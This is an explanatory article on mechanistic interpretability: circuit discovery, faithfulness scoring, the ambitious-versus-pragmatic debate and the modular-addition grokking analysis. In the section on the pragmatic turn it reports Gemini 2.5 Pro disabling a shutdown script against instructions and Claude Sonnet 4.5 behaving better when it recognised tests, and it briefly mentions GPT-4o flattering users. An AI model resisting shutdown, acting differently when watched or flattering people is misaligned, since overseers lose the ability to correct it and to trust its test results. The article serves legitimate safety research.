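# How far mechanistic findings on narrow algorithmic tasks reach

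## What reverse-engineering a narrow task means

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to recover the computation a neural network performs. Researchers examine the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and its activations, the numbers it computes for each input. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and "reverse engineering" has been a common term for it since.

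Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers. People now use it loosely, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, counted four meanings. One covers all interpretability research, and another covers only the work of a particular community. The useful meaning is their narrowest technical one, research that finds the causal steps between a network's input and its output. A mechanism, in this sense, is that series of steps, stated so that interventions can test them. If an activation tends to be high when the text mentions France, that is a correlation, and the network may not use that activation.

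The most complete mechanisms researchers have recovered so far explain how a network does small tasks, such as adding two numbers or finishing one kind of sentence. To understand how researchers recovered these mechanisms, readers need a rough picture of the network.

### Inside a transformer

These networks are nearly always transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. An embedding has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

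Each token position then carries its vector up through the layers. No layer replaces the vector outright. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in, so that at any depth the vector is a running sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have written. This running sum is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the update at one layer in a form equivalent to this:

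h_new = h_old + attention(h_old) + MLP(h_old + attention(h_old))

Of the two added terms, attention is the one that moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at every position it has access to (in the usual language model, the current one and those before it). The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head also computes a "value" vector from the residual stream at each of these positions. It adds up the values in proportion to the weights and writes the result at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies, so an analyst can study the two separately.

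The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector at a position into a much larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and writes the result back. MLP layers often transform information that attention heads have brought in, or supply stored facts.

The final step converts the last vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. After "The Colosseum is in", a competent model gives "Rome" a higher logit than "Paris". Since the residual stream is a sum, an analyst can ask how much each head and each MLP layer contributed to that gap. The rest of the method seems to depend on being able to do this.

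### Narrow tasks, in toy models and in real ones

A narrow task is a single, clearly bounded behaviour, such as naming the city where a landmark stands, or completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Some narrow tasks are also fully specified, which means a known rule gives the right answer for every possible input. Modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, is fully specified, but the landmark task is not, because no rule produces "Rome" from "Colosseum" and the answer has to be learned as a fact. General behaviour is what a model does across the open-ended inputs it receives in use, where nobody has a rule to check it against.

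Readers often confuse two kinds of study of narrow tasks. In the first, researchers train a small network, called a toy model, on the narrow task alone, and they can often run it on every possible input. In the second, researchers take a language model already trained on a large amount of text and study one thing it does, which they can isolate only by writing prompts that elicit it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that a task in such studies is a human concept with no formal specification, and the dataset stands in for one. The heads and neurons involved in that behaviour may also contribute to many others.

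Readers cannot tell from the task alone which kind of study they are reading. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built about 75,000 addition and subtraction questions from all pairs of one-digit and two-digit numbers. The task is fully specified, but the models are pretrained language models. Llama-3.1 8B got 95% of the additions right, and GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model from 2019, got essentially none. Explaining how a toy network adds does not establish how Llama adds. The word "toy" is also ambiguous, since Elhage and colleagues use it for transformers with one or two layers and no MLPs, which are small but learned from ordinary text.

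### From a behaviour to an algorithm

Reverse-engineering a narrow task usually produces a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. In the simplest version, the components are attention heads and MLP layers, and the connections are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls "circuit" a "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined term", which is fair. The procedure for finding a circuit is more settled. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe it as a pipeline in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

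Reverse-engineering a narrow task begins with a behaviour that the model performs reliably, which rules out addition in GPT-2 Small, and a number that measures it. That number is usually the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, here "Rome" minus "Paris". The subtraction cancels the effect of any component that raises every city's logit equally. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probability because components contribute additively to logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The logit difference can also mislead, because an intervention that merely damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

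The next step is to write pairs of prompts that differ only in the thing under study, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experiment can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Pairing the English sentence with its Italian translation would instead locate where the model represents the language of the text. Neither pairing would find components that register "the answer is a place", because both prompts in each pair share that property. Mueller and colleagues say that the second prompt largely defines the task.

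The analyst then uses activation patching, which means replacing an internal activation with one from another input and measuring how the output changes. For example, the analyst runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites a single activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that layer's output carried some information about the landmark. The analyst repeats this for every layer or every head. Path patching lets the replacement reach only one later component, so it tests the connection between two components instead of a single component.

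Patching runs in two directions. Putting a wrong activation into a good run ("noising") tests whether the model needed the original activation. Putting a good activation into a wrong run ("denoising") tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small example to show why one test can't replace the other. Suppose component C needs correct input from both A and B. Noising A reveals its role by breaking the answer, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still wrong. If C needs correct input from only one of them, noising A does nothing because B still supplies the correct input, while denoising A restores the answer. Real transformers contain both arrangements, including backup heads that take over when an analyst disables the head that normally performs the task.

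After patching, the analyst keeps the components that matter. In the workflow that Rai and colleagues describe, the analyst scores each connection on each prompt, often with a gradient-based approximation because full patching would take too long. The analyst then averages the scores over the dataset and takes the smallest set of top-ranked connections that recovers a target share of the model's performance, usually at least 80%, on prompts held back for testing. Averaging relies on the model handling every prompt in the same way, which the workflow doesn't check. Recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is a better result than recovering 90% with 10%. Some circuits are very small. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred individual neurons in Llama-3.1 8B were enough to control whether a verb agrees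 with its subject, as in "The parents are" against "The parent is".

A circuit at this stage is only a list of parts, and explaining it means stating what each part does and how the parts together produce the answer. The standard small example is the induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer transformers. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". At the final B, a head in the second layer attends to the position with that information and raises C's logit. These steps form an algorithm that could be written in a few lines of code.

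Because the hypothesis is explicit, it also makes predictions, and the last step is to test them by intervention. If the hypothesis is right, overwriting everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts should preserve the behaviour. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, also replaces activations inside the circuit, but only with those from inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow prompt pairs while searching and a wide range of prompts for this final check. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of prompt tested. In practice, researchers revise and retest the hypothesis several times, though published papers tend to show only the last round.

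### Scoring a circuit

Researchers usually sum up how well a circuit does with a number for its faithfulness: the share of the full model's performance on a task that remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled. The formula is

f = (m(C) − m(0)) / (m(G) − m(0))

where m is the chosen measure, averaged over the prompts, C is the circuit running alone and G is the full model. The 0 stands for an empty circuit, that is, the model with all the components a circuit could draw on disabled. Subtracting m(0) from both parts stops a circuit from taking credit for performance that would be there without it. Say the full model has an average logit difference of 3.0, the disabled model 0.5 and the circuit 2.5. Then f = (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8, and the circuit recovers four fifths of what there was to recover.

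The score can fall below 0, when the circuit does worse than the disabled model, or rise above 1, when the circuit does better than the full model. Scores above 1 can occur because some heads consistently push against the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out will look better than the full model.

"Disabled" can also mean several things. Researchers can set an activation to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on the paired prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value, with no reason to count as neutral for the model. The choice of method affects the faithfulness score. If another method put the baseline at 1.5 instead of 0.5 and left the other two numbers unchanged, the same circuit would score 0.67, though usually the circuit's own number would change as well. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that faithfulness can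 change substantially with the method, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites this result as the reason for its own checks. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the parts were disabled. Even a high score concerns only which parts belong to the circuit, and doesn't show that anyone has correctly described what they do.

### When the prompt sets the meaning

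In the addition tasks, 7 means the same thing in every prompt, so training can build that meaning into the weights. Other tasks depend on associations that appear only in the prompt. In "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. Who loves pie?", the answer is Ann, but nothing the model learned in training connects Ann with pie. Swapping the two foods changes the answer to Pete without changing the weights. The model has to form the link between person and food while it reads and look it up when the question comes.

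This linking of items for the length of one prompt is called binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) study it in *Mixing Mechanisms* with sentences like these. Binding also includes linking a variable to its value in code, or an object to the box that holds it. A binding task can be fully specified. The rule "return the name from the clause that mentions the food in question" answers every prompt like the one about Ann and Pete. So a task can have a clear rule even though its symbols mean something new each time, and a mechanism that relies on fixed meanings cannot solve such a task.

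Anyone considering serious work on reverse-engineering a narrow task has three questions to settle. The first is whether narrow tasks are the best use of the method. Sharkey and colleagues worry that a field limited to toy models and hand-picked subtasks will produce methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety. The second is whether the results generalise from a toy model to a language model, and from the prompts used to find a circuit to prompts nobody tried. The third is how the analysis and the reach of its findings change when meaning is set in the prompt.

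## The case for and against studying narrow tasks

Interpretability researchers have argued since at least 2023 about whether narrow tasks are worth studying. A researcher with six months for a project could choose a narrow task, such as training a tiny network to sort lists and trying to explain every weight in it, or tracing how a pretrained language model completes one sentence template, like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. The researcher could instead start with something worrying that a current model does, such as behaving better when it recognises a test, and use whatever method helps explain it.

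People usually call the two sides ambitious and pragmatic. Ambitious interpretability aims to understand completely how a network works. Pragmatic interpretability tries to make progress on a particular safety problem and accepts partial understanding if that is enough. Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic approach to teams that need safety interventions soon, and the ambitious approach to anyone who wants a long-term guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour. They add that ambitious results still come mainly from small, controlled settings, and that nobody knows how well those results carry over to the most capable models.

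### Why start small

An algorithmic task is fully specified, so the correct output is known for every input. Someone who trains a network to sort lists can compare what an explanation predicts with what the network does on each input. The network has learned only to sort, so they can't mistake unrelated computation for sorting, and it is small enough for one person to inspect all of it. In a language model, a wrong explanation can last for years because nobody tries the prompt that would refute it.

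Researchers can also use a small network with a known mechanism to check their tools. If causal scrubbing, the strict replacement test from the previous section, approves an explanation of the network that is known to be false, the fault is in the test. Researchers can't run this check on a behaviour whose mechanism is still unknown.

Small networks can also help explain puzzling phenomena that arise elsewhere. Researchers find the smallest network that still shows the phenomenon, reverse-engineer it, write down which findings should hold more widely, and then look for them in larger models. Work on modular addition took this approach to grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples starts to generalise much later in training. The last step is easy to skip, but it is the one that connects the findings to other networks. Even enthusiasts don't expect the specific method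 a network uses to add numbers to appear in many other tasks.

The usual argument for seeking a *complete* explanation begins with cases that behaviour can't settle. A trustworthy model and a model that behaves well only during testing will produce the same test results, but an account of the internal computation might separate them. Complete understanding may also stay useful after the models it came from are replaced, since people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

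Ambitious researchers can also point to progress. The 2022 explanation of GPT-2 Small's behaviour on the John-and-Mary sentence involved more than two dozen attention heads and left out the MLP layers. Networks trained to have very few connections now yield far smaller circuits for behaviours of similar difficulty, though these networks were built to be readable and are not the ones people use. Every existing explanation still scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers use weaker tests and tighten them as they go.

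The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, thinks the ambitious side should start with smaller models. When its researchers presented *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks released in January 2026, they wrote that the field had put too much work into partly understanding enormous models and too little into "fully understanding slightly complex models". ARC more or less understands one network with 32 parameters but has failed to understand one with 432. It regards explaining these networks as practically a precondition for explaining a language model, because language models can easily do the same tasks. This doesn't strictly follow, since a language model may do the tasks differently. Still, a method that fails on 432 parameters seems unlikely to succeed on billions.

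Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, proposes an intermediate target, which is to estimate a network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by deduction from its weights, at least as accurately as one could by running the network on samples with the same amount of computing. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), ARC's executive director, rests this programme on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists have almost always found when a regularity surprised them. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that a search process like training could produce explanations as well as networks. Christiano thinks the second assumption is more likely false than true, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before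 broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

The argument for pursuing an approach with a 10% chance of success is that it provides insurance. Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, in which case somebody will need a different kind of approach. The approach is also specific enough that, if it fails, there is a fair chance ARC will know within a year.

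A sceptic can answer that complete understanding of a large model is impossible, because a network trained on much of the internet absorbs more detail than any person can hold in mind. Taking one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since being certain of one answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, and that involves all the same detail. If the ambitious researcher settles for good but fallible arguments, the result is partial understanding, which is what the pragmatist was offering. ARC avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't require a human to read the explanation. It describes its own approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

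### Does a template task represent anything?

The objections to template tasks in language models are different, and some of them come from people who are happy with toy models.

The John-and-Mary template is convenient for experiments, but web text seldom contains sentences of exactly that form, so training gave GPT-2 Small little reason to be good at it. The model's behavior on the template is probably a by-product of mechanisms that serve other purposes, and a description based on the template alone could get those mechanisms wrong. Language models also seem to represent more features than their activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. Features that are inactive on the template may share the same heads and become active on other text. Properly explaining the model's behavior on the template might therefore require studying the broader range of text it learned from.

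On this argument a toy model can be the better choice. Researchers learn less from it about language models, but they can study it on everything it was trained on, and its limits are obvious. The defence of template tasks is that some important questions are narrow. When a deployed model does something strange on one kind of prompt, somebody has to explain its behaviour on that kind of prompt, even if the explanation refers to the rest of the training data.

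Researchers can measure how well a component's nickname describes its work on ordinary text. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue, the sceptics Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt debated this with Neel Nanda. One of their examples was the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. They estimated that replacing such a head with a few lines of code that did only strict induction would preserve around 10–20% of its contribution to the model's predictions. By that estimate, "induction" describes a minority of what makes the head useful. Nanda gave an example with a more successful explanation, a head in GPT-2 Small that stops the model from wrongly repeating earlier words. The explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect when tested on the full range of text, though a more specific version recovered only 30–40%.

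Shlegeris and Greenblatt had a deeper worry about such percentages, which researchers calculate like faithfulness but with loss as the measure. Suppose a baseline that predicts words only from their frequency has a loss of 7.0, a strong model has 2.0 and a weaker model 2.1. The weaker model recovers (7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 4.9 / 5.0, or 98% of the gap between the baseline and the strong model. An explanation of the strong model that also scores 98% could therefore cover only what the weaker model can do, such as use grammar and recall common facts, and leave out every ability that made the strong model worth worrying about. Greenblatt roughly estimated that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by about this much, and that useful explanations of a large model would therefore need to reach something like 99%.

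Nanda found this "a compelling point" but didn't accept the threshold. He argued that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being one per cent better at everything, and that an explanation could capture those things without capturing the rest. Some of the missing performance may also be caused by the experiment itself, because replacing one part of a network disturbs other parts that had adjusted to it.

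This argument makes some narrow tasks look better. A commenter on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* pointed out that if researchers judge an explanation on one narrow task, its performance on other text no longer matters. Greenblatt agreed, provided the task is the right one. On a task where GPT-3.5 does half as well as GPT-4, an explanation that preserves 80% of GPT-4's performance must contain something GPT-3.5 lacks. He suggested programming problems, and expected 80% to be much harder to reach there than on web text. The John-and-Mary sentence can't serve as such a task because GPT-2 Small, which is far weaker than either model, already completes it.

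### Goals, beliefs and complex systems

Some researchers leave mechanistic interpretability because narrow tasks don't address the questions they care about. Tan (2024), in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, wanted to know what a model's goals and beliefs are, and cared how a network does modular addition only if the insight extended to such higher-level questions. Six months of work hadn't brought Tan closer to answering them. Tan looked for the circuit behind refusals in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, and found little. Tan also thought it "pretty damning" that the John-and-Mary circuit was still the most interesting one anybody had found in a language model.

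In the alternative, which Tan calls prosaic interpretability, researchers experiment on whole systems and build up general statements about them. One example to follow is the work on the reversal curse, the finding that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to conclude that B is A. Tan compares this approach to inoculation, which doctors practised long before anyone had a germ theory of disease.

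A commenter replied that such studies barely look inside the model, so "interpretability" is an odd name for them, but agreed that researchers may as well skip the internals when they can make general statements about inputs and outputs. Those statements seem weakest where a model behaves differently when tested, the case that motivates the ambitious side. Tan's complaint about the lack of circuits in larger models is also dated, since the subject–verb agreement circuit described in the previous section comes from a model with eight billion parameters. But verb agreement is hardly closer to goals and beliefs than addition is.

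AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a broader objection, which would apply even if circuits were plentiful. It argues that large networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the important behaviour appears only at the level of the whole. Meteorologists, similarly, don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If the kilobyte captured the model, a far smaller model would do the same job. A short explanation would also lose the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which is where accidents tend to happen.

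An AI Frontiers article supports this view with past research. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model did one task, but the components they found performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. The article recommends working from the top down instead, with methods that read and alter patterns of activity across many neurons.

Success on a fully specified task does little to answer this objection. Such a task has a short rule, so a short explanation was always possible. Finding it shows that networks can learn compact algorithms when they exist. But Geoffrey Hinton remarked in 2018 that if simple rules existed for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph, someone would have solved the problem long ago. Failures on small tasks are more informative. ARC's 432-parameter network is far simpler than the weather but still hard to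 explain, which suggests that some of the difficulty does not come from scale.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts responds to the claim that networks are too complex to interpret. He argues that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. This is a good argument for optimism about experiments, because a researcher can read and change any activation at will, but it doesn't show that the resulting explanation will be short. Christiano doesn't require the explanation to be short. He holds that trained networks differ only in complexity from other systems that mathematicians have explained. On that view, a computer would find and use the explanation, and no human would need to keep it in mind.

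### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Nanda runs, announced that complete reverse-engineering was no longer its goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. Ambitious work, including the team's own, had progressed less than the team had hoped. Models had become capable enough to show behaviours that researchers could previously only speculate about. Most existing techniques worked poorly on those behaviours, which involve large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments.

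The team now begins with a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help if achieved, such as stopping models from recognising tests. Usually nobody can measure progress towards it directly, because it concerns future models. So the team picks a proxy task that researchers can try on today's models and that has an objective result. A proxy task is good if success at it would make the team believe it had come closer to the goal.

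The leading example comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving accordingly. Anthropic's researchers recorded activations on prompts that described a test and on prompts that described a real user, then subtracted the difference from the model's activations as it ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that ambitious reverse-engineering was no use at all here and that a crude subtraction worked. The team notes that the subtracted difference might also carry concepts related to misbehaviour, which could have produced some of the 8%, but they doubt that this happened.

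The team's reason for insisting on a task comes from its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. This technique re-expresses a model's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The team kept improving how accurately the technique reconstructed the activations, but Nanda says he learned little from the first half of the year. The team learned more once it tried to use the features for something. It had expected classifiers built on them to hold up better on unfamiliar data, and by and large they didn't. The technique did prove good at finding things that nobody was looking for. Similarly, a researcher studying a narrow task can raise a circuit's faithfulness score from 0.8 to 0.9 without learning whether the circuit is useful for anything.

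The team also tries simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before finishing a list of maths problems, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. The researchers rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first, and the model then complied every time. Starting with a circuit analysis would have taken far longer, and there was no particular reason to expect a better answer from it.

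*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* leaves limited room for research driven by curiosity. It advises researchers to start somewhere likely to matter, explore freely for a fixed period (the team aims for two weeks), and then look for a proxy task that confirms they have found something. They can choose the task after exploring, but if a real effort turns up none, they should probably drop the idea. The team doesn't consider toy models and GPT-2 Small likely to matter, because studying them can too easily end up explaining quirks that exist nowhere else. It still allows such projects, but they need a more convincing goal and proxy task than others do.

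Work on narrow tasks can meet that standard more easily than it seems. A proxy task can be as simple as predicting the effect of a particular intervention, and any decent circuit analysis makes such predictions. But a study of list-sorting usually doesn't link its predictions to a goal that matters.

Richard Ngo, commenting on the post, objected to this style of reasoning as a whole. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and that a rule favouring work with foreseeable benefits within ten years would have excluded theirs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* partly concedes this. The team disagrees internally about how much undirected work there should be, but wants some of the field to do it. Their claim is about what the next researcher to choose a project should work on. They expect the field to have too much curiosity-driven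 work already, because most researchers are drawn to it anyway.

### Two scoreboards

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 reply by Yogesh, accepts that researchers need feedback but asks what the feedback rewards. A project can be judged by whether it taught anybody something about how a model works or by whether it improved some number, such as the rate of deception. Pragmatic interpretability promises to use both tests, but Yogesh expects the second to take over because its results are easier to read. Research that uses a model's internals takes more resources than prompting yet has to beat prompting on the same number, so a project that explains something but loses that comparison will end.

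*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* gives the example of NLA, a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. NLA's developers warn that the describing model may infer things the activations don't contain, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description. NLA might well help with monitoring, but the paper still treats it as a failure of understanding, and possibly of safety too if the description reports reasoning that never took place.

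The Google DeepMind team had anticipated some of this. In their post, they say that a proxy task can be about understanding, and give the example of an experiment in which some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it. So the definition of a proxy task doesn't favour intervention, but the incentives still might. One could check by looking at what pragmatic teams publish over several years to see which projects they continue.

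Potts agrees with parts of both cases. He argues that causal theories have always proved useful eventually, contrary to the view that AI is engineering and can do without theory. He also lists cases where interpretability improved models. The discovery of induction heads, for instance, helped researchers design better versions of a rival to the transformer. But he concedes that he has no such example for safety. When an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users to an extreme degree, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, without using any circuit as far as the public knows. He wrote this before Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, which may be the kind of case he wanted, although that result came from a subtraction rather than a reverse-engineered mechanism. He also warns colleagues against choosing only toy problems in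 the hope that someone else will apply the methods to something important.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Much of the disagreement persists because people defend or attack three claims at once: that narrow tasks are the easiest place to succeed, that they are good practice in using the method, and that we can learn about general behaviour from their results. Any one could be true while the others are false.

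Knowing whether narrow tasks are the easiest to explain requires a success rate, which the published literature can't supply because researchers who fail to explain a task usually don't publish. Better evidence would come from drawing tasks at random, deciding in advance what counts as a complete explanation and counting the failures, then doing the same for behaviours that aren't narrow. ARC has at least reported its failures, which suggest that, with the methods it has tried so far, models become hard to explain somewhere between 32 and 432 parameters.

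Having an answer key helps in training researchers, because beginners can find out when their explanations are wrong. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), on evaluating interpretability research by running it, uses ten published analyses as replication exercises, including modular addition, balanced brackets and the John-and-Mary sentence. Such exercises are convenient to mark, but that doesn't show that people who complete them get better at anything else. Testimony on this is mixed. Google DeepMind reports that the skills and tastes of mechanistic interpretability researchers transfer well to other safety problems. Tan, who stresses that this is a sample of one, learned good habits, such as not fooling oneself, but little about how to train or evaluate language models. A proper test would give the same unfamiliar problem to people who spent their first months on narrow tasks and to similar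 people who spent them on something else, and compare the results.

Claims about general behaviour need the most evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims by the kind of evidence that supports them, using a scheme from the statistics of cause and effect. For example, if a layer's activations predict when a model will refuse harmful requests, this shows only that the layer contains information about refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim an effect for the prompts and conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against a new kind of attack. Evidence about average effects also doesn't establish what would have happened on one particular prompt if an activation had been different.

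Most circuit studies support claims about how interventions affect a fixed set of prompts. To extend a finding from a narrow task to general behaviour, a researcher would have to specify beforehand which other prompts or models it should cover, and then test it there. Success on the original task is weak evidence that the finding extends further, and the reasons for choosing the task can make that evidence weaker. A sorting network follows a short rule and does only one thing, which makes an explanation easier to find, but these are also two of the main ways in which it differs from a language model in use. Joshi and colleagues would hold the pragmatic side to the same standard. An intervention that works on a proxy task has shown an effect under the conditions of that task, and researchers still need to explain why it should work on the next model.

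## Recovering an algorithm from the weights: modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Interpretability researchers have probably studied this task more thoroughly than any other. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one small transformer does modular addition in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Later papers have filled a large gap in their account and disputed one of its steps.

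The transformer had one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and its task was to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. Each input consisted of a, b and an equals sign, where the network gave its answer. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs and tested it on the rest.

Early in training, the network got every training pair right and most other pairs wrong, so it had memorised examples without learning the rule. Thousands more passes through the training data changed its outward behaviour little. Then, after around 10,000 passes, accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. This late jump is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. It is puzzling because the network was already making almost no errors on its training data, so training had little left to correct.

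### Addition as rotation

The network's solution is geometric. If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are equally spaced around a circle, with a at the angle 2πa/p, then adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the same point, which has the same effect as taking the remainder. The numbers can also go round the circle in larger steps, with a at the angle 2πka/p for frequency k. In the formulas below, w stands for 2πk/p.

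A network can hold a point on the circle as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A third identity compares the sum with a candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The left side reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which means that c is the right answer. The last layer can easily compute the right side, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c and can serve as weights. The logit for c is a sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) terms over several frequencies k.

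With p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1, the sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. For c = 2, the angle is one full turn and the cosine is 1. For c = 1 and c = 3, the angle is a seventh of a turn too large or too small, and the cosine is about 0.62. The cosine is about −0.22 for c = 0 and c = 4, and about −0.90 for c = 5 and c = 6.

With seven possible answers, one frequency separates the best answer from the second best by 0.38. At p = 113, the second-best answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, and the gap shrinks to about 0.0015. Choosing another frequency k doesn't widen the gap because 113 is prime, so a different k only changes which wrong answer comes second. The network could magnify the gap with large weights, but a logit gap of 10 would require multiplying the cosine by about 6,500. Weight decay penalised large weights during training by shrinking every weight a little at each step.

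Adding the scores from several frequencies solves the problem. At k = 14, the runner-up is the answer 8 away from the right one, with a score of 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. At k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is 0.008, while the right answer's is 2. Two frequencies aren't enough, though, because the answer 16 away scores 0.994 and 0.961. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

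### Evidence in the weights

The researchers first applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings. The transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and measures how much of each frequency the list contains. A list of 113 numbers has 56 possible frequencies. The trained embeddings contained a significant amount of only six, and the later parts of the network used five of those.

Attention supplies at least some of the multiplication that the first two identities call for. At the equals sign, each head divides nearly all its attention between a and b. The weight on a is close to one half plus a wave that depends on both numbers. If δ stands for that wave, and v(a) and v(b) for the values the head copies, the head outputs

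(½ + δ)v(a) + (½ − δ)v(b) = ½(v(a) + v(b)) + δ(v(a) − v(b))

The values are also made of waves, so the last term multiplies waves together. In two of the four heads, this gave products at a single frequency. In the other two, the δ terms had opposite signs and cancelled, so together these heads mostly passed on a larger copy of the embeddings.

In the MLP, 433 of the 512 neurons each mostly followed a formula built from products of waves at a single frequency. The weights from the neurons to the logits lay almost entirely in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, the neurons' activity closely matched cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). A sum of five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in the logits across all inputs and answers.

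The researchers also intervened on the network, because a close fit doesn't show that it depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%. When the researchers deleted the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing (about 4.73). Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, showed the same pattern with three or four frequencies each, though the particular frequencies differed.

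### What happens during grokking

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier snapshots of the network, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the Fourier algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those five frequencies are removed from the logits, so it stays low as long as the network relies on memorisation.

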